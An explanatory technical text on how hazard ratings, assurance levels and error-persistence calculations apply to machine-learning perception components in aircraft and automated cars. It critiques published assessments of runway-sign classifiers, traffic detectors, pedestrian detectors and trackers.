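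A component can sometimes have a lower assurance level than the function it supports, but only if the design ensures that no single failure or development error can cause the failure condition by itself. Suppose an aircraft loses its steering only if two independent computers are both wrong, and the loss would be catastrophic. Under ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the development guide, one computer can stay at level A while the second goes as low as level C, provided that the second computer's own failure would have no worse effect than its level allows. Alternatively, both computers can be at level B.

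This rule requires independence in design as well as hardware, and independence is harder to establish for neural networks. Two teams may choose different architectures but train on similar images, so that both networks fail in the same fog. Dalla Corte reports that EASA wants particular care taken to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors, and that regulators do not yet accept any reduction in assurance level for AI-based systems. A designer who puts an ML component in a level C function must therefore develop that component to level C, whatever else is in the design.

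### Detecting other aircraft

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) assesses a system that looks for other aircraft. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, carried out the project in 2020 and 2021. A neural network marks aircraft in each camera image, and conventional tracking software links the marks from one image to the next. The assessment covers two uses, one in which the system advises a pilot and one in which the aircraft flies itself and depends on the system to avoid collisions.

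The main ratings from the hazard table are below. A "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure condition | System advises a pilot | Aircraft flies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Announced loss, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Announced loss, threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, detected | Minor | Hazardous |
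| Wrong output, undetected, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, undetected, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

An unannounced loss is rated one class more severe when there is no pilot. It is hazardous even when no other aircraft is nearby, because the arrival of one would be enough to make it catastrophic. If the loss is announced, the rating drops to minor when a pilot can take over the lookout. In the autonomous aircraft, it drops to minor only if there is no threat at the time.

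Wrong output is worse for the autonomous aircraft because the aircraft acts on it, whereas a pilot who received a false alert could look out of the window to check. If the system reported an aircraft that was not there, the avoidance function might command a dive close to the ground. Cima and colleagues therefore rate undetected wrong output as catastrophic whether or not there is real traffic nearby.

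Some rows concern nuisance more than collision risk. The system should give no alerts below 300 feet, where vehicles and aircraft on the ground would trigger it. Failure to suppress these alerts is rated major, because they would distract the crew during take-off or landing. A missing or misleading video picture is rated only minor.

The major rating for a display that fails to show traffic data is hard to reconcile with the others. In that failure, the crew gets no alert about a visible aircraft. An unannounced loss with a threat present has much the same effect but is rated hazardous. A row's severity class seems to depend partly on whether the analysts split it by threat.

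Cima and colleagues list six assumptions behind the ratings:

1. The crew will be ready to look for dangerous traffic themselves.
2. The system's failure alert and a procedure in the flight manual will cover an announced loss.
3. The crew will not become less watchful because the system is there.
4. The video picture is optional information, and the crew can decide how to avoid traffic without it.
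5. An autonomous aircraft will take appropriate action once it receives a report that the system has failed.
6. Neither other collision-avoidance systems nor air traffic control will keep the aircraft apart. This assumption belongs to the catastrophic rating for an unannounced loss.

The hazardous ratings for a loss with a threat also cautiously assume no help from air traffic control, which may not be available where these aircraft fly. The ratings for the piloted aircraft depend on much more optimistic assumptions about the crew.

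### What the pilot is worth

The difference of one class can be turned into a number. Let p be the probability per flight hour of an unannounced loss, and q the probability that a threat appears before anyone notices. With the helicopter objectives given earlier, the row with a threat requires:

- with a pilot: **p · q < 10⁻⁷**
- without a pilot: **p · q < 10⁻⁹**

If a threat appears during one outage in ten, p has to be below 10⁻⁶ with a pilot and below 10⁻⁸ without one. The limits in the row without a threat also differ by a factor of 100, so a pilot raises the limit on p by that factor at every value of q.

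Classifying the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic is justified only if the pilot misses no more than one threat in 100. If pilots missed one in ten and each missed threat ended in a collision, a system that barely meets the hazardous objective would allow up to one collision in 10⁸ flight hours, ten times the catastrophic objective. The hazard table contains no measurement of how often pilots miss other aircraft, so the choice of class assumes the factor of 100.

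The assumption that pilots stay equally watchful is especially doubtful. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. A pilot who has flown for months with a reliable traffic detector may well look out less often, which would weaken the protection that the detector's milder rating depends on.

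The distinction between "threat" and "no threat" also works better for broken equipment than for ML errors. A camera can fail when no other aircraft is nearby, and the crew may reach the airport before one approaches. But a network can miss an aircraft only when one is present. Not every missed aircraft is on a collision course, but q is bound to be higher for misses than for random equipment faults. Using the same value for both would understate the danger of a miss.

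Cima and colleagues argue elsewhere in their report that a monitor should not lower the network's assurance level. Their fault tree and the levels they assigned are confidential and left out of the public version, so outsiders cannot check whether a practical design could meet those levels.

### One network at three levels

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, explain the assurance levels for the three versions of the runway sign classifier discussed earlier. In the display version (level D), the system reads each sign aloud, and a pilot who hears nothing can still see the sign. In the warning version (level C), the system alerts the crew to a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they do not react. This version works only during taxiing, and the pilot can switch it off or override it. The autonomous version (level B or A, depending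 on the category of aircraft) sends the signs directly to the software that steers the aircraft.

All versions share the same network and the same basic requirements, including that the system should find and read at least 95% of signs correctly. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the figures arbitrarily for their example. A network that misses one sign in 20 would satisfy this requirement at both level D and level A. The assurance level affects how thoroughly engineers must specify, review and test the network, but it does not by itself reduce the number of signs the network may miss, so someone has to set that limit separately for each use.

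For the display version, Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that their method could meet all the level D development and verification objectives of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. They treated the training images as part of the requirements, so reviewers checked the images much as they would check a written specification. Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a slide presentation on the same project, says more cautiously that the team had either satisfied each objective or justified an exception. For example, they did not run the network on aircraft hardware, because that step is much the same for ordinary software.

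The tests were small. The data consisted of 500 flight-simulator images, 30% of them for testing, and about 50 real images from cockpit videos. The network found more than 99% of the signs. Dmitriev and colleagues call this precision, but they divide correct detections by the number of signs present, which most ML engineers call recall. This measure includes missed signs but not false alarms. Even a perfect score on 200 independent images would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.5%. That may be enough for a convenience feature whose user can see the sign anyway.

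Level C adds objectives that are difficult to apply to a neural network. For instance, developers must show that their tests exercise the whole structure of the code. This is useful in ordinary software, where an untested branch may hide a bug, but almost any image runs through all of a neural network's code, so full coverage reveals little about which images the network would get wrong. Low-level requirements are also a problem, because no designer decided what each of the network's numbers should do.

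Dmitriev and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as measuring which neurons the tests activate. They also suggest using differently built ML components in parallel, so that each needs only level D instead of C. According to Dalla Corte, regulators do not yet accept this kind of reduction for AI.

### Guidance for a helicopter pilot

Dalla Corte applied the whole process to a runway alignment system, a hypothetical aid for helicopter pilots landing in clear daylight. The ML component takes 12 seconds of flight data, such as position, speed and heading, and predicts how far the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. Ordinary software uses the prediction to draw a correction towards the runway centreline, and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

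The assessment rates misleading guidance as major, which requires assurance level C. It rates loss of guidance as only minor, even if the crew gets no warning, because a helicopter pilot can still see the runway. It rates an unannounced loss of the traffic detector as more severe because the crew could take the lack of detections to mean there is no traffic.

The hazard table also includes failures of the monitor, which checks whether the flight data lie within the ranges the designers built the model for, such as a ground speed of 120 to 160 knots. Letting unsuitable data through has the same effect as misleading guidance, and blocking good data has the same effect as losing the guidance. One of these failures is major and the other minor, so a safeguard can need the same assurance level as the network it protects.

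Dalla Corte then needed a limit on the network's errors, because the assurance level does not provide one. The thesis proposes the exceedance rate, the share of test predictions that are wrong by more than a tolerance τ:

**ExR(τ) = (number of predictions with error above τ) / (number of predictions)**

For a function whose worst failure is major, the proposed limit is 5%, minus a margin ε in case the model performs worse in service than in testing. For minor failures, the limit is 10%. The limits are Dalla Corte's own, chosen to be demanding but achievable, and in the thesis they are one of several requirements that a complete system would have to meet.

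The margin determines how much test data the developer needs. Dalla Corte requires that the true failure rate lie within ε of the measured rate with at least 99.99% confidence, and suggests Hoeffding's inequality for the calculation. With n independent test samples, this gives:

**2 · exp(−2nε²) ≤ 0.0001**

Solving for n gives about 49,500 independent samples for a margin of one percentage point, and the model may then exceed the tolerance on no more than 4% of them. A model with no exceedances would need nearly 2,000 samples. Flight data taken five times a second are not independent, since an error at one moment makes an error at the next more likely. The thesis lists this correlation as a source of uncertainty. A developer who counted every sample as independent would claim far too small a margin.

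The tolerance matters as much as the percentage. Dalla Corte starts from a navigation standard that allows 0.3 nautical miles during an approach and arrives at a maximum of 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres) in each direction, which is several times the width of a large runway. A predictor that assumed constant speed and heading would stay within 370 metres over 10 seconds unless the helicopter accelerated at about 0.75 g, so almost any predictor could pass. Designers may choose a stricter tolerance, but meeting the maximum would not show whether the guidance leads to the runway.

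The thesis deals more successfully with errors that cluster in certain conditions. Besides the overall limit, it sets a limit for the worst groups of test data, which is 7.5% where the failure is major. In an illustrative table that sorts images by light and visibility, 0.3% of predictions exceed the tolerance in daylight with more than 5 kilometres of visibility, but 4.8% do at night with less than 1 kilometre. The average over all the images is about 0.8%, which understates the rate on low-visibility nights by a factor of about six.

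But the worst group has only 96 samples, so by the same inequality and at the same confidence, its true rate could be more than 20 percentage points higher than the measured rate. Dalla Corte leaves this margin out of the limit for groups, arguing that the limit is meant to find weak spots and that adding samples of rare conditions would make the data less representative. But a limit of 7.5% gives little assurance when the measurement is so uncertain. A separate test set could provide more samples of the rare conditions while keeping the main set representative.

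The 5% is also a share of predictions, whereas the hardware objective for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Comparing them requires a further assumption about how many consecutive errors would mislead the pilot.

### Steering after touchdown

A system with a similar name received a much more severe rating. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assesses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway centreline after it lands. Most of the team work for GE Aerospace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the research, which does not represent FAA policy.

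Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three perception units. In each unit, a filter rejects unusual images, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle. A flight management system combines the estimates and instructs the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assumed level A from the start because they wanted a demanding test for their method of arguing that a system is safe. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what an assessment without that assumption would have found.

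Paul and colleagues identify four failure conditions above the level of the network: loss of steering, incorrect steering, loss of the correction data from all the units, and dangerously misleading correction data. They rate all four as catastrophic because the aircraft could no longer land safely. Unlike the analysts of the traffic detector, they give no credit for a pilot's supervision, so the rating is the same with or without it. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that a pilot has little time to take control of an aircraft veering across a runway.

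They list two further failure conditions at the level of the network. The network may give wrong answers when an image is noisy, tilted or stretched, or the filter may reject images that differ from the training data, so that the network gives no answer. They also count any other behaviour of the network as a failure condition if it can contribute to a failure higher up in the system. This includes an ordinary wrong answer to a normal image, which an ML developer would accept as part of a good model's error rate. An analysis that looks only for faults would miss such errors.

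Researchers at Stanford published the network in the example, along with simulated images of one runway. They did not intend it to land an aircraft, and they kept it small so that a verification tool could analyse it. Its input is an image of only 8 by 16 pixels. In tests on 26,396 images, its average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. Darkness affects all three cameras, so if the three units run the same network, they may well all be wrong at the same time.

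To catch wrong answers, Paul and colleagues add a requirement that the flight management system announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This rule does nothing if two of the units agree on the same wrong position. When it does work, it turns misleading data into an announced loss of data, which the hazard table also rates as catastrophic. An announcement helped with the traffic detector because a pilot could take over. Here it would help only if the aircraft had another way to steer, which the design does not include.

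The requirements in the report specify what the network must calculate and that its training images must cover all known variations, but they set no maximum for its errors. Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to express the failure probability of an ML model in the way engineers do for traditional sensors. Without an answer, nobody can show that the system meets the objective of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

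Paul and colleagues base their safety argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that does not fit the existing standards. The specification must capture what the stakeholders want, the product must meet the specification in foreseeable conditions, and any part that the specification does not call for must have no unacceptable effect. The last property is hard to apply to a neural network because engineers cannot trace its parts to particular requirements. Paul and colleagues instead require that every failure condition they have identified be covered by a requirement on the component or on the equipment downstream. They note that it is hard to prove that the list of failure conditions is complete.

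### The rules in late 2026

European guidance for aviation ML is still provisional. EASA's *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 (March 2024), covers systems that assist humans or work with them, and leaves advanced automation, including fully autonomous systems, for a later document. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules are available.

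The paper also limits how critical an ML application may be. As Dalla Corte explains, EASA does not at present accept ML where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, which restricts ML components to level C and below. Because no reduction of level is available either, a designer cannot get round the limit by adding a second channel. Applied to the cases above, it gives the following result:

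| System and use | Worst rating or level | Within the initial limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign classifier, reads signs to the pilot | Minor (D) | Yes |
| Sign classifier, warns and brakes | Major (C) | Yes |
| Helicopter runway guidance | Major (C) | Yes |
| Traffic detector, advises the pilot | Hazardous | No |
| Sign classifier, steers the aircraft | Level B or A | No |
| Traffic detector, autonomous aircraft | Catastrophic | No |
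| Steering after touchdown | Catastrophic (A) | No |

The traffic detector is the surprising entry, since it only advises a pilot who is supposed to be looking out for other aircraft anyway. It exceeds the limit because its analysts considered what happens when another aircraft is on a collision course. If they had rated only the loss of the function, without considering a threat, the worst rating could have been major. The limit therefore gives applicants a reason to describe failure conditions in general terms, so reviewers have a reason to ask in which situation each failure would do the most harm.

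EASA has begun to turn the guidance into formal rules. Its notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications would apply first to the areas of aviation that the Act names, and EASA intends to extend the framework to other areas later. The notice is a proposal for comment and does not bind manufacturers.

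Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE has been working on ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that defines a development process for ML components. Tan described it as still a draft in October 2026. The FAA's August 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours existing standards where they fit, according to Paul and colleagues. Those standards provide a severity class and an assurance level for an ML component, but no agreed limit on how often the component may be wrong.

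## Calculations of how long an error may last

Any limit on how often a machine-learning (ML) component may be wrong depends on what counts as one error. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a detector that gets 99.9% of them right still makes 108 errors an hour. A car that acted on every error would be undrivable. Designers therefore usually combine successive images rather than have the system act on a single one, so the system fails only when errors last long enough or occur close enough together.

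Developers usually measure errors per image, because they test on sets of labelled images. But a safety objective concerns a whole encounter, such as the approach to one sign or pedestrian. To calculate the error rate per encounter from the rate per image, an analyst needs to know the error persistence, meaning how long an error lasts or how many successive outputs it affects.

The simplest way to combine images is a vote. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues take a detector that scores 90.2% and accept a pedestrian who is detected in at least two of three images. If the images are independent, the detection probability rises to 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 + 0.902³, or 97.3%. The 90.2% is an average precision, which also reflects false detections, so it is only a stand-in for a detection probability. But three images taken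 within a tenth of a second are nearly identical. If the detector gets either all three right or all three wrong, the figure stays at 90.2%.

### The time available

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection, and the fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the car reaches a safe state or starts emergency operation. The sum of these two intervals must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval. For example, a short circuit in the power steering might be able to pull a car out of its lane in 200 milliseconds. A check that runs every 50 milliseconds and a relay that cuts the motor within 30 milliseconds would be fast enough, because together they take at most 80 milliseconds.

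This definition is hard to apply to a detector that overlooks a pedestrian, because no fault has occurred. Such errors fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise in road vehicles without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. It is unclear when to start timing the error, because the network has had the weakness since training, and the pedestrian may have been in view for some time before the miss began to matter. It is also unclear how the car would detect the error, since "no pedestrian" is the correct output for an empty road.

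Analysts can calculate how long an error may last by working backwards from the hazard. They find the last moment at which the vehicle can still stop, then subtract the reaction time to get the deadline for a correct detection.

In the runway-sign system that Pai analyses, an aircraft taxiing at the maximum of 30 knots and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop. It covers another 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react. That leaves 19 metres of the 85-metre detection range, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system could collect its twelve images in this time at about ten images a second.

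At 15 knots, the same calculation leaves 57 metres, or more than seven seconds, for detection. An error that lasts 1.2 seconds would use up all the detection time at the higher speed but only a sixth of it at the lower one. The time limit for perception errors therefore depends on the situation, although designers can use the worst-case limit for every situation.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, set requirements for a car approaching a crossing at 60 km/h. The detector must identify pedestrians from 50 metres, which they describe as the comfortable stopping distance. At the deceleration they assume, 20 km/h every second, the car would stop in 25 metres, leaving another 25 metres, or about 1.5 seconds, to detect and react. A camera that takes 30 images a second would take 45 in that time.

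Their persistence requirement is that the detector should miss an object in no more than one frame out of five. They give two reasons. The car may not have enough computing power to identify every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last only one frame.

The rule is a ratio, so it does not set a limit on consecutive misses. Nine misses in 45 images would satisfy it on average, even if they were consecutive and made the pedestrian disappear for 0.3 seconds. But the second reason covers only isolated misses, so the rule makes more sense if it applies to every stretch of five images, which would rule out two misses in a row. This requirement is strict, since a detector that missed 10% of images at random would break it in 8% of all five-image stretches.

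Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the one-in-five rule because they had no processing chain that would produce the necessary evidence. They did measure the detector's log-average miss rate, which averages its misses over several settings. The rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant pedestrians look small, so the detector would probably have broken the rule at the distances where early detection matters most.

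### Twelve images of a runway sign

Pai turns the safety objective for the runway-sign system into a limit on the network's error rate:

1. **The target.** The minor rating allows at most 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. The fault tree, whose use for ML errors is disputed, gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The average flight meets two signs, which halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai describes this as a target per taxi operation, but after the halving it works as a target per sign.
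2. **The confirmation rule.** Post-processing confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images are hits, so the alert fails if at least 7 are misses.
3. **The formula.** If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

**P(no alert) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12**

4. **The solution.** C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

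If the network misses one image in ten (p = 0.1), the probability that the system gives no alert is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000. This is a quarter of the target.

The tolerable miss rate depends strongly on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, it is about 0.083 if the system needs seven hits and 0.17 if it needs five. (Pai, using a graph, gives a range of 0.087 to 0.177.) Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues chose five hits in their 2024 assessment and arrived at a tolerable miss rate of 0.19. They used a Poisson distribution but acknowledged that a binomial one would be more precise. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when events are rare, but at this rate the system misses almost one image in five. With five hits and a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives 4 × 10⁻⁴, which equals the budget before it was halved and is twice the halved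 target.

Requiring fewer hits also makes it easier for false detections to trigger an alert. Suppose the network detects a sign in 10% of images that contain none, again independently. Among sets of twelve such images, about 5 in 10,000 would have at least six false hits, but 43 in 10,000 would have at least five. Pai leaves false detections for later work and says that omitting them makes the present requirements more optimistic than they should be.

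### When the misses come together

The binomial formula treats the images as independent, although all twelve show the same sign in the same light within about a second. In their report on the traffic detector, Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a series of images. One is an isolated quirk of the network that changing a single pixel might correct, so the next image is no more likely than usual to be wrong. The other occurs where the network had little training data or the task is harder, and it tends to cause errors in consecutive images.

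Suppose that 1% of signs are hard, perhaps because the sun is behind them, and that the network misses 90% of images of these signs. If it misses 9.2% of images of the others, the average miss rate is still 10%. The system will confirm almost none of the hard signs, so the probability of no alert is about 1%, which is 200 times the figure for independent misses.

Another simple way to represent persistence is a two-state chain in which each image is a hit or a miss. After a miss, the next image is a miss with probability s, and after a hit, it is a miss with probability a. The overall miss rate is a / (a + 1 − s). A run of misses lasts at least five images with probability s⁴, since four more misses have to follow the first. That probability is 10⁻⁴ if s is 0.1 and 0.41 if s is 0.8.

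Both versions can have the same overall miss rate of 10%, with a equal to 0.1 in the first and about 0.022 in the second. A test on separate still images could not distinguish them. On video of an object that stays in view, at 30 images a second, the first detector would lose the object for five or more images in a row about once an hour, and the second about every four seconds.

These are the results for the runway-sign system, with the network missing 10% of images in every case:

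| Pattern of misses | Probability of no alert per sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | One quarter |
| 1% of signs are hard | 1 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| Two-state chain, s = 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻² | About 290 times |
| All twelve images right or all wrong | 1 × 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

If the network missed 10% of images of ordinary signs at random, the system could meet the target only if fewer than about one sign in 6,700 were hard.

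Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but replies that developers may use the binomial model only to set the requirements, not to verify them. For verification, they must test the finished component on realistic image sequences, where the dependence will show up in the results.

This is a good answer for verification, because the target per sign is itself a requirement, and a network with any of the last three patterns in the table would fail it. But it does not justify the limit of 0.1 per image. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, and that the requirements are therefore the minimum needed. However, networks with clustered misses also lie in that range, and they can meet the limit of 0.1 while missing the target per sign by a factor of 50 or more. A developer who treats 0.1 as the goal during training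 could find out very late that the system does not work.

Another of Pai's requirements does limit clustering. It allows no more than 18.7% of the images in a set of twelve to be misses, which means at most two. Pai gets the percentage by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses. But a network with independent misses at a rate of 0.1 would exceed the limit for 11% of signs, so it can hardly be an absolute limit for every set.

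Pai also estimates how much test data the developer needs, using the same inequality as Dalla Corte. Keeping the measured error rate within 0.012 of the true one, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, takes 26,393 independent samples. Strictly, each sample must come from a separate approach. A developer who collected that many approaches and kept all twelve images from each could test the target directly. About 15,000 independent approaches without a failed alert would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴.

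Salay and colleagues build the dependence into the calculation from the start. Their template for a safety argument divides driving into conditions that affect perception and gives each its own formula for getting from errors per frame to a hazardous sequence of errors:

**P(sequence) = Σ P(sequence | condition j) · P(condition j)**

The sum runs over every condition j. If rain makes a car misjudge the position of an oncoming vehicle, they think it reasonable to treat the errors in successive frames as independent. If the cause is the other vehicle's reflective surface, the problem persists from frame to frame and the independence assumption fails. The example with 1% of hard signs is this sum with two conditions. The length of the hazardous sequence can also vary, since a faster oncoming car leaves time for fewer misses.

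Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, apply the template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Tracking software keeps tracking the vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At the ten frames a second used in their calculation, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. But their safety argument conservatively counts every frame in which the detector misses the vehicle as a crash. The detector's miss rate is about 0.23 and a stopped vehicle appears in 0.22% of frames, which gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame. At ten frames a second, that would be about one crash every three minutes.

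The probability of 14 misses in a row is far lower, but how much lower depends on persistence. With a miss rate of 0.23, it is about 10⁻⁹ if the misses are independent and about 1% if s is 0.8. Salvi and colleagues tested the detector on still images, so their results cannot establish which figure is closer. Counting every miss is cautious, but too pessimistic to help decide whether the car is safe.

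### Persistence in recorded driving

In some published examples, errors lasted much longer than a second. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a real object that a detector missed for about 16 seconds. In another case, tracking software followed a false object for 19 seconds, about 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 8 metres per second. The 19 seconds contained only 39 frames, or one every half second. At that rate, the same limit of nine missed frames would allow a miss to last about 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds in the system that Salvi and colleagues describe. A requirement on persistence should therefore state a time as well as a number of frames.

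That work aims to measure how much harm such errors could do. For a missed object, it calculates the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision, given the reaction time and relative motion, and records the peak. For a persistent false object, it calculates how much speed the car would lose by braking unnecessarily.

A simple case shows why duration matters so much. A car travels at speed v towards a stationary vehicle at distance d, and its reaction time is t. To stop in time, it must brake at:

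**deceleration = v² / (2 · (d − v · t))**

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, has to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared to stop within 45 metres. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead for one second, the required braking doubles to 7.5, which is an emergency stop. If it misses the vehicle for another half second, the required braking doubles again to 15, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver, and the car crashes.

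Misses can also cluster at the start of an encounter. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports tests in which a car drove at 10 and 25 miles per hour toward a stop sign partly hidden by a person. In the faster test, the perception models all missed the sign, which led to an unsafe condition. Some simulations showed a similar pattern, in which the models all missed the sign at first and detected it late. An average miss rate over the whole approach would understate this problem, because the later detections may come when the car no longer has room to stop.

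These cases show that long runs of errors happen, but not how common they are. A developer with labelled video could estimate s by counting how often a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. Separate estimates for different distances and conditions would be better, since a single value of s can hide rare long runs. With s at 0.8, only about one miss in 1,000 would last 32 frames, which is 16 seconds at two frames a second, but a stretch of bad conditions could make such a run much more likely. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise recommends that health monitoring take account of both the frequency and the duration of perception failures.

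### What tracking repairs and what it delays

A tracker links the detections of an object over time and estimates its motion. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. If the detector misses a car for a few frames, the tracker can use the predicted position instead. It cannot do this for an object that the detector has never found, so a tracker would not have helped with a stop sign that every model missed from the start.

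Longer gaps are a problem because standard filters assume that errors are uncorrelated over time, as Cima and colleagues point out. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show what can happen when this assumption is wrong. Their example comes from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, in which a laser-based detector loses a distant car for three time steps and then finds it again. Before the gap, the tracker is 99.9% sure that the car exists. If the detector misses a real car 5% of the time, independently at each step, the probability that the car still exists after three misses is:

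**(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11**

After three misses, the tracker has almost dropped a car that is still there. Motro and Ghosh therefore add a hidden state for whether the object is currently detectable, which changes over time according to a two-state Markov chain. Objects are detectable 95% of the time, and the effect of a change halves with each step. The same three misses now leave the probability that the car is there at 0.875, because a single undetectable period can explain all three.

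Persistent false objects lead to the opposite mistake. In another KITTI scene, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together look like a vehicle. The detector gives this "vehicle" a confidence of only about 15%, but detects it in frame after frame. Motro and Ghosh calculate that a tracker that treats four such detections as independent could assign a 99.8% probability to a vehicle that does not exist. Their remedy is to track suspected false objects as well and monitor how they behave. A false vehicle is unlikely to move, and it tends to disappear when the car's viewpoint changes.

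They tested these changes on ten scenes with 281 vehicles, using a score that combines missed vehicles, false ones and confused identities:

| Tracker | Strong laser detector | Lightweight laser detector |
|---|---|---|
| Models both kinds of persistence | 86.6 | 74.7 |
| Ignores persistent misses | 86.4 | 73.4 |
| Ignores persistent false objects | 81.4 | 60.6 |

Modelling persistent false objects improved the score much more than modelling persistent misses. This does not mean that persistent misses matter less for safety, because the score gives a missed vehicle in the car's path the same weight as a false one at the roadside.

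A tracker that keeps lost objects for longer will also keep false ones for longer. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness (events) instead of full images, to recover vehicles that an ordinary detector misses in some frames. The method can turn an occasional false detection into a continuous one if noise produces enough events in the same place.

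Some trackers avoid this by ignoring objects that appear only briefly. The method in *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards sequences of fewer than five frames as probable false detections. It also fills gaps by adding predicted positions to the earlier frames, but only after the detector has found the object again. This improves the score on recorded video, but a moving car cannot use it because the car needs the object's position during the gap.

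Every confirmation rule also delays the response to real objects. A rule that needs five frames takes half a second at ten frames a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about eight metres. The delay can occur twice if the tracker drops an object and has to confirm it again.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect of such a gap in motorway scenarios where the vehicle in front temporarily disappeared from the car's perception. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds consistently delayed emergency braking, by an average of 0.6 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Software can also lose an object's history while still detecting the object, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, when the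 software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her.

The time needed to confirm a detection must be subtracted from the time available. The runway-sign system has 1.2 seconds for detection, and six hits take 0.6 seconds at ten images a second, which leaves 0.6 seconds for misses. If the network misses the sign for the first 0.7 seconds and then detects it in every image, the alert will still come too late for an aircraft taxiing at full speed.

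## Fault trees, Bayesian networks and Markov models

These timing calculations give the probability that a machine-learning (ML) component fails in one encounter, such as the approach to a sign. Safety objectives apply to the whole system, so analysts must combine that probability with the effects of the pilot, the brakes, other equipment and the weather. A fault tree does this by combining separate failures. A Bayesian network is more suitable when one condition, such as rain, makes several failures more likely. Analysts can use a Markov model when one error can lead to another.

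### Combining failures in a fault tree

According to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, and Boeing developed them further for aerospace. In a fault tree, the unwanted outcome is the top event, and the causes at the bottom are basic events. The analyst gives each basic event a probability and works upwards. For two independent events with probabilities p and q, an "and" gate gives p · q. An "or" gate gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is approximately p + q when both are small.

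In a fault tree for the runway-sign system, the top event is the aircraft passing a "no entry" sign. This happens if the pilot misses the sign and no alert appears. The alert may be missing because the ML component did not confirm the sign or because some equipment failed. This example assumes that the ML component just meets Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign, and uses invented figures of 10⁻⁵ for equipment failure and 0.01 for the pilot missing the sign.

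**P(no alert) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴**

**P(aircraft passes the sign) = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶**

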